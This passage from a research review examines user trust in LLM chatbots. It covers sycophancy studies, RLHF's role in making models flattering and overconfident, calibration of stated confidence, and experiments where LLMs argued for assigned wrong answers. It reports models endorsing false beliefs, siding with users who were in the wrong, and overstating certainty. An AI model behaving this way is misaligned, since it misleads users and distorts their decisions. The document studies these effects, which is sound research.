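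Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended far more on the person than on the question or the chatbot's tone. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. They also did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they accepted more of its answers. The researchers measured this trust after the task, so the task may have affected it. Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, although people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. Familiarity with AI terms didn't predict checking, but it did predict more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

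Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted warmth as a reason not to trust the chatbot. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

Yazan and colleagues kept the content of the answers constant, but in practice making a model warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real LLM conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on these replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to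 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to about 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one illustration, a sad user says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one expresses sympathy and tells him he is right.

Two further tests point to warmth as the cause. Training three of the models on a cold, concise version of the same conversations left their accuracy about the same or improved it. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be. The models date from 2024, and newer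 ones may behave differently.

Warmth can make people accept more of an LLM's answers while making those answers worse. In a study cited by Yazan and colleagues, people trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In its simplest form, the model agrees with a user's false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader form, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user literally said, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to a user who writes "I think I did something wrong".

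Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, so the figures are for models that developers have since replaced.

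Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how agreement affects people. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its competence and reliability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

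These results don't show that agreement raises trust above its normal level, because people may have trusted the other chatbot less after it condemned them. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

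Human-like presentation mattered surprisingly little in these experiments. A warm, informal style didn't change how far a reply swayed people's judgement of the conflict. Nor did telling them that a human had written it, although this did raise their trust in the writer. People who thought the reply came from an AI rated it as less trustworthy and yet were just as influenced by it, so a low trust rating was no protection. Friendly greetings had a similarly small direct effect on reliance in *Rel-A.I.*

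Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher for emotional support, validation and giving a clear sense of what to do next, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

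A longer study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, some of them with no chatbot. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful and were readier to act on its advice. They were still more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but the gap narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The statistical analysis linked this narrowing mainly to feeling understood, and found no sign that it came from feeling more certain. In a final study, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

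When a chatbot agrees with people, they can become more willing to return to it and follow its advice without becoming convinced that its information is better. Researchers who ask users only whether the chatbot is knowledgeable might miss most of this effect.

Trust also varies with the kind of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement as three things people notice in a chatbot. Chatbots that seemed obsequious got lower trust ratings (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), and those that seemed excited got higher ones (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. The results fit the idea that flattery reduces trust when people recognise it, but they are correlations between impressions, and people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to see its politeness as grovelling.

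Users often don't recognise how a chatbot's agreement affects their trust in it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They noticed that the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas, but mostly failed to notice that agreement had led them to rely on a chatbot too much. Disagreement could also backfire. When one participant had a mistaken theory about a problem, the less sycophantic chatbot told him the cause was overfitting, meaning that the program had learned its training examples too closely to handle new ones. He kept his theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

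Ordinary users also rarely complain. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 1.3% reported a problem with trust, while about 10% were positive about the behaviour. Some positive comments compared it to the affirmation therapists use. People who never noticed the sycophancy wouldn't appear in such discussions, so the figures don't measure how many users it affects.

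### How training rewards the manner

A model can end up confident or flattering without its developers intending it. The best-documented early case is that models rarely used hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "maybe". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models from 2023 and found that only 5% of their answers contained any words about certainty unless the prompt encouraged them. Answers that mention no doubt sound confident by default. When 25 people saw the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions, they relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain it's...".

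Zhou and colleagues traced this habit to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Earlier versions of GPT-3 used hedges more often than expressions of certainty, and the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. In RLHF, a common form of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to build a reward model, which predicts which answers raters will like. Zhou and colleagues gave one reward model the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

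Raters were biased against hedged answers, but their choices don't quite show that they liked confidence. Hedges were more common in the answers they rejected (5.02%) than in those they preferred (4.47%), and they chose hedged answers less often than either plain or emphatic ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%, against 2.72%).

These differences are small, but training can greatly magnify a small preference. In the usual model of raters' choices, the chance that they prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

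$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developer then adjusts the LLM to earn higher rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised version of this step, the new probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with the user 62% of the time. By the first formula, agreement is then worth an extra reward of about 0.5. If β is 0.1, the second formula multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that used to agree with users in 10% of its answers would now agree in 94%. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the direction is the same. Nothing in either formula refers to truth, so accuracy counts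 only as far as raters notice it and reward it.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies found that some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF, but often couldn't tell whether the reward, the optimisation method or both were responsible. The paper works out how a bias in raters' comparisons can pass into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. It proposes stopping training from increasing the model's agreement with users' opinions, while otherwise keeping the result as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

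Raters' preferences can't be the whole cause of sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warm using example replies, not ratings, and the models still became more likely to endorse false beliefs. The researchers had predicted this because kindness and a reluctance to contradict often go together in human text, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. A developer could therefore remove every bias from the ratings and still create a sycophantic model by giving it a warm personality. The researchers note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users.

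Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and keep coming back for it. But developers also risk a public backlash like the one in 2025, after which OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update. The flattery in that update was obvious, and a milder version might not have provoked the same reaction.

### When a manner carries information

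A feature of an answer helps people judge it only if the feature appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{feature})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{feature})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a chatbot opens every reply with "Amazing question!", the greeting is as common before wrong answers as before right ones, so it shouldn't change the reader's confidence. If it makes people accept more answers, it raises RAIR (the rate at which they adopt right advice) and lowers RSR (the rate at which they keep their own right answers). Removing the greeting would reverse both changes without making people better at spotting errors.

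Words about certainty can help users judge an answer if the model's choice of words follows its accuracy. Among the 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 53% of answers expressing certainty were right, compared with 32% of hedged answers. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, though a far weaker one than "I'm certain" suggests.

Sycophancy also makes agreement less informative. Suppose a man is in the wrong in half of his quarrels, and he asks an adviser who supports him 90% of the time when he is in the right and 10% of the time when he isn't. If the adviser supports him, there is a 90% chance that he is in the right. Suppose he instead asks a chatbot that supports him just as often when he is in the right, but 51% of the time when he isn't, the rate that Cheng and colleagues measured on the Reddit posts. If the chatbot supports him, the chance that he is in the right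 is only 64%. The two replies could be identical, so reading them more carefully wouldn't show him the difference.

Users can avoid some errors on factual questions by leaving out their own guess. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher added a wrong guess to their test questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", both the original models and the warm ones made more errors.

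## Do users learn from experience when to trust an LLM?

### How much people trust a machine at first

Research on older algorithms gives two accounts of people's starting trust that at first seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

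People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The model made mistakes, but the human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger on this task and nearly twice as large on another, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Even people who had seen the model do better than the human forecaster chose it less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, and this difference was significant in three of the four experiments that tested it. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

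*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people made estimates with the help of advice. Lay people estimating things about a picture, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

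Timing explains much of the conflict. In the 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen the model make mistakes had more confidence in its forecasts than in human ones. The aversion appeared after people saw the mistakes. Control matters too. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Neither attitude is universal. According to *In Praise of Computation*, people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about evenly. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many didn't.

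Chatbot users' situation usually favours algorithm appreciation. They often ask because they have no answer of their own, they can edit what they get, and nobody shows them a list of the chatbot's past mistakes.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people's reliance on an LLM changes as they use it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In one, they had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. Students got about 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing.

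Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how often participants switched.

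Students received the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong on that question. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback and replaced some of the LLM advisers with people. The LLM was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

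The table shows how often participants switched to the LLM's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participants | Feedback | LLM always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Students, sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Students, sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
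| Adults, mostly sure of their answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people relied much more on an LLM that had been right. Without feedback, whether it had been right made no significant difference (38% versus 48%).

The 67% is the share of students who gave up a correct answer, of which they had been 95% sure on average, because a previously reliable adviser argued against it. Students with the helpful LLM kept their own right answers at a rate (RSR) of 0.33, compared with 0.79 for those with the unhelpful one. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record was reasonable, but students couldn't tell from the record which answer would be the adviser's first mistake. Feedback therefore helped people choose how much to rely on the LLM overall, which Guo and colleagues distinguish from choosing when to rely on it.

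Some students in the third experiment saw a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", instead of a conversation. They followed it 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations, but with feedback they also learned to prefer the helpful source, by 25% to 6%. People may simply have been learning how well the adviser's answer predicted the correct one, without developing any special trust through conversation.

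Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the LLM disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted a series of false arguments were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the LLM was unreliable. Even with feedback, 61% of students in the first experiment switched to the always-wrong LLM's final answer, although students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

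Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an LLM and 65% of the time when it was a human. The difference was there from the start. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, 83% switched to the LLM's answer and 50% to the human's. The instructions called both "an advisor", but 94% of the participants who had the LLM guessed that it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue for an assigned answer, and nearly half the time they had chosen a different answer themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer an LLM to an expert.

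A perfect record also increased an LLM's influence more than a human adviser's. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people switched to the answer of an LLM that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. One possible reason is that human advisers without much knowledge of physics gave poor explanations even when arguing for the right answer.

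Trust in the LLM started high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. In the fourth experiment's fairest comparison, the gain from a perfect record was 16 points, from 74% to 90%, and it was only marginal in another version of the analysis. This fits the older research, in which people trusted an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes.

LLMs probably mislead people less easily in everyday use than in these experiments. The questions were hard, participants earned no money for accuracy, and they had only five short conversations with the adviser, all in one sitting. The LLMs had also been told to argue for an assigned answer. An ordinary chatbot's errors might cluster in obscure topics, which users could learn to avoid, whereas the errors in the experiments followed no such pattern. However, ordinary errors are scattered among many right answers, so they could be harder to notice than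 four wrong answers in a row.

In the experiments with students, those who reported more expertise in the subject were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted persuasion better. Flattery, a form of sycophancy, was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion.

### Which uses of a chatbot provide feedback

Without being told the answers, a user can still compare the chatbot's answers with things she already knows. On questions with two options, if she is right with probability $u$, the chatbot is right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

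$$P(\text{agree}) = ua + (1-u)(1-a)$$

Suppose a user is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions about a subject she knows well. A chatbot that is always right will agree with her 90% of the time, and one that is right half the time will agree with her 50% of the time. She can therefore estimate a chatbot's reliability from how often it agrees with her, without an answer key. But if she is right only half the time, they will agree on half the questions however reliable the chatbot is.

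Jones and colleagues created this second situation by choosing the questions for the first four conversations so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. This made the experiment cleaner, but it removed a clue people may have in ordinary life. Their finding that people don't learn without feedback therefore applies best to subjects the user knows little about. Those are also the subjects people most often ask about. A chatbot that does well on familiar questions may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

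Some everyday uses provide feedback within minutes. A spreadsheet formula returns an error, or the menu the chatbot described isn't on the phone. This feedback can be incomplete, because code can run without errors and still have a security hole. Jones and colleagues point out that the outcome of financial, dietary and career advice may come much later. The outcome may also have several causes, so someone who gets no interview after a chatbot rewrites her application can't tell whether the letter, her qualifications or the competition was responsible. Users may never get clear feedback on answers to historical, interpersonal and political questions.

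Feedback can also make a chatbot seem more accurate than it is. If 20 of its last 100 answers were wrong but the user noticed only five, it will seem to be right 95% of the time rather than 80%. The longer she keeps missing errors, the surer she may become of the wrong figure. Someone who instead gives up on a chatbot after a bad experience stops getting evidence, so she won't find out if a later version is better.

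### Losing and regaining trust after an error

A single bad outcome can temporarily outweigh an AI's good record. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who learned the outcomes of their predictions came to trust an accurate AI more over time. But when following the AI left someone worse off in one case, they trusted it less in the next and made worse predictions. These results were exploratory and predate the wide use of chatbots.

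Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied a longer run of errors with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision and then learned the result. For most questions, higher confidence meant the answer was more likely to be right. But for one group, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong, each with a confidence of 70–100%.

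After those errors, participants bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in a group that never saw the errors. They made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group, and earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2, even though the system had gone back to behaving as it did before. Five right answers given with low confidence reduced earnings less, to 4.2 cents per question.

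Participants could also bet that the system was wrong, so strictly speaking, their bets measure how sure they were of their own decisions about whether it was right. A lower bet may mean that they no longer knew how to read the system's confidence, which isn't quite the same as distrusting its answers.

Another experiment varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. One error had no significant effect on people's bets, but three or more did. People who saw nine made the right decision 72% of the time up to the fortieth question and 84% of the time in the last twenty, so they had largely relearned how to judge the system. But they still weren't willing to bet as much on their judgement. Their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who saw no such errors were betting 6.8.

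The loss of trust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. This caution is sensible if the two kinds of error have a common cause, but if they don't, people will rely too little on a part of the system that works well.

Slow recovery isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. After $r$ more right answers and $w$ more wrong ones, a simple Bayesian estimate of its accuracy is

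$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{8+r}{10+r+w}$$

Five errors in a row lower her estimate from 80% to 53%, and she then needs 20 right answers in a row to return to 80%. By the same formula, the four confirmed errors in Jones and colleagues' first experiment would lower her estimate to 57%. That makes it less surprising that 61% of the unsure students still followed the LLM, though they also had the record of their own answers to consider.

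Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show how people feel about an error a week later. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which included an LLM that was right half the time, provides newer evidence that confirmed errors reduce reliance, this time on a real chatbot. It didn't test whether reliance recovers, because the LLM's record never improved.

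### What people do when nobody marks the answers

People say they adjust how much they check LLM outputs in everyday use. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. About two-thirds of those who used LLMs had noticed a hallucination. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. Two participants had cut back to using ChatGPT only as a supporting tool, and others had returned to ordinary web searches or become more careful.

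Some of the 31% lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given her now made her feel insecure. A single example lowered such people's trust when months of use hadn't, presumably because they had never recognised an error before.

Many participants decided what to check according to the stakes. One said he would trust an answer "100%" if it was all right to be wrong, but "more like 70-80%" if it had to be correct. His habit may be sensible, but his description mixes up two things. The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on what the reader will do with it. What changes is the value of checking, which is worthwhile when

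$$(1-p)L > c$$

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the expected loss from acting on it unchecked is greater than the effort of a check that would catch the error. The expected loss is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the loss a wrong answer would cause. Suppose an answer is 95% likely to be right and takes five minutes to check. If a mistake would waste an hour, the expected loss is three minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. If it would waste ten hours, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. A user with perfectly calibrated trust would therefore still check some answers but not others.

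In the survey, 38% said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. These figures probably overstate how much people check, since some who claimed to check everything also said they accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

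Ryser and colleagues also found that some people rely on intuition to spot hallucinations, and recommend doing so when checking isn't feasible. Intuition can catch an answer that looks odd, but it is much less useful against a plausible hallucination, which the user may miss and count as another success.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did with an LLM instead of asking them about it. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used the LLM to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the LLM's answers and told it to stand by them if challenged. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and a clustering program grouped similar sequences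 of actions.

Five patterns were associated with how many of the planted errors people accepted:

- People who accepted more errors while planning the trip copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Those who accepted fewer copied less and sometimes revised what they had pasted.
- Reading the task carefully before turning to the LLM went with accepting fewer errors.
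- In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the LLM went back to it for each item. More independent participants read its answer once and then worked through the list themselves.
- When summarising the article, the first group scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while the second made small, precise edits.
- A few people paused over a doubtful ranking, asked the LLM about it and then accepted its answer.

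The last pattern, seen in nine participants, shows how doubt can fail to protect a user. These participants asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but they asked the LLM that had made the mistake. One participant explained his disagreement to the LLM and reported that "it convinced me". Questioning the LLM in this way isn't verification, which requires evidence other than the answer itself. Participants also had a search engine beside the chatbot, but with 15 minutes for each task, asking the chatbot another question may have seemed quicker.

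These patterns are correlations, and they partly result from how overreliance was measured. Someone who pastes a paragraph containing three planted errors into a summary will score higher for overreliance than someone who pastes one sentence, even if both trust the LLM equally. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task. Liu and colleagues hope software could eventually use such signals to adapt its help to the user, but say they don't yet have enough data to build a predictive model.

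Chatbots run by companies, hospitals and public bodies give users even less to learn from. A customer may use an airline's chatbot only once or twice, and may assume that the airline has approved its answers. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin found few studies of such systems in real settings and drew mostly on related research. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism. In the other studies, it is therefore often unclear whether people who accept a false answer never doubted it, doubted it without checking, or checked and missed the error.

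Ryser and colleagues' participants said they were more careful with some kinds of question than with others, but none of the reviewed studies tested this by comparing riskier and safer topics in the same experiment. It is also unclear whether people get better at recognising risky topics with repeated use. The review cites evidence that even professionals can struggle to tell where an AI system will perform poorly, so expertise may not be enough.

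An organisation may be responsible for its chatbot's errors even when users fail to catch them. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, but it could help only customers who thought to look for it.

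## Does it help when a model says how sure it is?

Most chatbot users never learn which of the answers they accepted were wrong. A confidence signal, such as "85% confident" or "I'm not sure, but...", could warn them before they act. For this to work, the model's stated confidence has to match its accuracy, and the user has to understand the signal and have a better option than accepting the answer.

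### Where a confidence score comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for estimating an LLM's confidence and sorts them into three groups. One group uses the probabilities the model computes for its words, another uses the agreement among repeated answers, and the third uses the model's own report of its confidence. Researchers can also train a separate program, called a probe, to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity.

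An LLM computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. This works less well for ordinary sentences. A model asked for Australia's capital may give "Canberra" a low probability as the first word only because the answer could equally begin with "The capital is". For short answers, they instead asked the model whether its own answer was true, a method known as P(True). In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), "True" is option A, and the probability of the letter A is the confidence score. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes a variant for conversations in which the user supplies details bit by bit, which asks whether the information so far is enough to show that the model's answer is the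 only correct one.

Developers can also ask the model the same question many times. If 14 of 20 answers match, the model's confidence is 70%. This method, called self-consistency, would have exposed the three different birthdays one model gave for Adam Kalai. It can't expose a mistake the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception. Generating 20 answers also costs about 20 times as much as generating one.

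A probe uses a model's internal activations during a response to predict whether the answer is correct. Training one requires questions with known answers and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

The simplest method is to ask the model to score its confidence, for example from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Researchers call this score verbalised confidence. It fits easily into a conversation, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not match the probabilities behind that answer.

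### How closely confidence follows accuracy

Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the test's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

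GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence score also did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. With buried evidence, it got 26 of 123 answers wrong, and 22 of those 26 had a confidence of 90 or more. Only five answers scored below 90, and four of them were wrong, so a low score was a useful warning but missed most of the errors.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores models on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower scores are better. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst (0.367). Two models beat the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so a reader who took its stated probabilities literally would have trusted it slightly too little. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

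Calibration is harder for forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and found every model overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, although their accuracy was comparable. Only Claude did better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%. The paper concludes that extended reasoning hurts calibration, whereas more reasoning effort generally improved it in *ConfidenceBench*. GPT-5.2 and Claude differ in much besides reasoning, so comparing them can't show whether extended reasoning hurts calibration.

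No method of obtaining a model's confidence is clearly the best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on GPT-4.1 mini, using 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. Stated confidence did best on another measure, which tracks how many errors remain as the least confident answers are withheld. But on 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a usable confidence figure only three times.

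Models can hold more information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports earlier work in which probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that separate internal signals track accuracy and stated confidence. One possible reason is that stated confidence reflects how committed the model is to its answer, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is an explanation that supports it.

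Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method called CalibSFT. When the researchers averaged the model's stated confidence over repeated answers that agreed, CalibSFT cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions like those in its training. On other kinds of question, ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.182, which is still slightly higher than the untrained model's error on the familiar kind.

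### Does "fairly certain" keep its meaning?

Most people express doubt in words rather than percentages, and a model's epistemic markers could be useful even if it used them oddly. If "perhaps" always came with 90% accuracy, a regular user could learn to read it that way. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether models are consistent enough for this. They defined the confidence of a marker as its track record:

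$$\text{marker confidence} = \frac{\text{right answers containing the marker}}{\text{all answers containing the marker}}$$

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers on a test and 40 of them are right, that phrase has a marker confidence of 80% on that test. The researchers calculated marker confidence for seven models on seven tests, covering subjects such as medicine, law and school mathematics, and checked how well it predicted accuracy on new questions.

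The figures worked well on the test they came from, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 8%. When the researchers applied them to a different test, the average error rose to about 18%, slightly worse than the 17% from simply asking the models for a number. A phrase's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the test, so "fairly certain" was less reliable where the model did badly. A user can't correct for this without already knowing how well the model does on that kind of question.

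Even the order of the phrases was unstable, so "fairly certain" might rank above "likely" on one test and below it on the next. The average correlation between the rankings on different tests was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. More accurate models were more consistent, though with seven models this is only a rough pattern. Liu and colleagues tested short answers in English, not long replies or hedges in other languages.

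A model might express its own confidence consistently even when that confidence is misplaced. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many didn't contradict it. For GPT-5, the confidence linked to an uncertainty marker on one set of questions differed from the model's confidence on similar questions by 0.11 on average, and from its confidence on a different task by 0.26.

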